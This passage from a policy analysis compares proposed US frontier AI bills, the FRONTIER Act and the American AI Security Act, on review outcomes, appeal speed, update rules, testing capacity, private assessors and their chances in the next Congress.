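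Developers also need to know why officials have restricted a model and what would change their minds. De Mooy wants every review to end in one of five outcomes, each with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. The FRONTIER Act does well at making officials explain their decisions. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer everything the order relied on, with no stated exception for classified material, and would bear the burden of proof. A Secretary might hesitate to rely on sensitive intelligence if it had to be disclosed, so Congress would probably need to add a way for lawyers with security clearances to see it.

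An appeal has to be quick to be useful. Under the FRONTIER Act, the first hearing is before the department that issued the order, and 45 days is most of the time a recent flagship model spends as the newest in its line. Letting a court review a provisional order within a week or two would fix this and still let the Secretary act immediately. The American AI Security Act needs a similarly quick review for disputes over recommendations, because a model would be obsolete by the time its developer won a six-month case.

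Rules for updates are harder to write. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after a "substantial modification", so much depends on how the Commerce Department defines the term. If every new safeguard classifier counted as one, Anthropic might have had to wait up to 60 days to fix Fable 5. Developers should be able to tighten safeguards at once and tell the reviewer afterwards. A change that loosens them, such as Anthropic's narrower biology classifier, could get a check of a few days. Publishing the weights or adding a major new capability would justify the full review.

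The more models the law covers, the harder it would be for officials to meet any of these deadlines. If all five major US developers released models as often as Anthropic and every 30-day review were extended by another 30 days, officials would have about 16 models to test at a time, twice as many as without the extensions. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a good argument for having the NSA run the cyber tests, but the agency would need help from CAISI or the national laboratories with biology and chemistry.

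CAISI would need more money to provide it. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. That draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This is ten times the centre's current budget, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

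The FRONTIER Act would avoid much of this shortage by using private assessors, but the companies they assess would hire them, so strict assessors might lose business to lenient ones. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, and an assessor could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The bill would also shield assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the job but removes one reason to be careful.

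Another weakness is that Commerce could raise the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it as training becomes more efficient.

### What could pass in the new Congress?

The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December. That schedule left the Senate very little time, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress.

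Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. If President Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. A bill that Trump strongly opposed would therefore have little chance, and he has told companies to police themselves.

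A version of the FRONTIER Act looks like the most promising starting point. The Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its outside assessors resemble the auditors that six companies accepted in Trump's accord, and the accord states that turning its own measures into law may eventually make sense.

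The hardest dispute may be over state laws. The July text would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Stronger state laws would then survive, which would please many Democrats but remove much of what companies and Republicans would gain from a federal law.

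The American AI Security Act will be harder to pass. It has sponsors from both parties, but it would impose the kind of mandatory check that Trump's order avoided. It must also clear the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee in the House. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a testing process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology instead of the NSA. Supporters could try to attach a narrower version to next year's defence bill, as lawmakers are now doing with controls on AI chips. In that bill, a review of only the cyber abilities of a few leading models would be easier to defend than a general licensing system.

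Stronger proposals would probably need a different president to become law. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Anthropic's requirement for a judge could attract members of Congress who distrust both the companies and the administration, but it may be harder to win support for because Anthropic wrote it. The main protections in Anthropic's proposal could still be added to another bill, especially if Democrats want to stop Trump's officials from repeating what they did in June.
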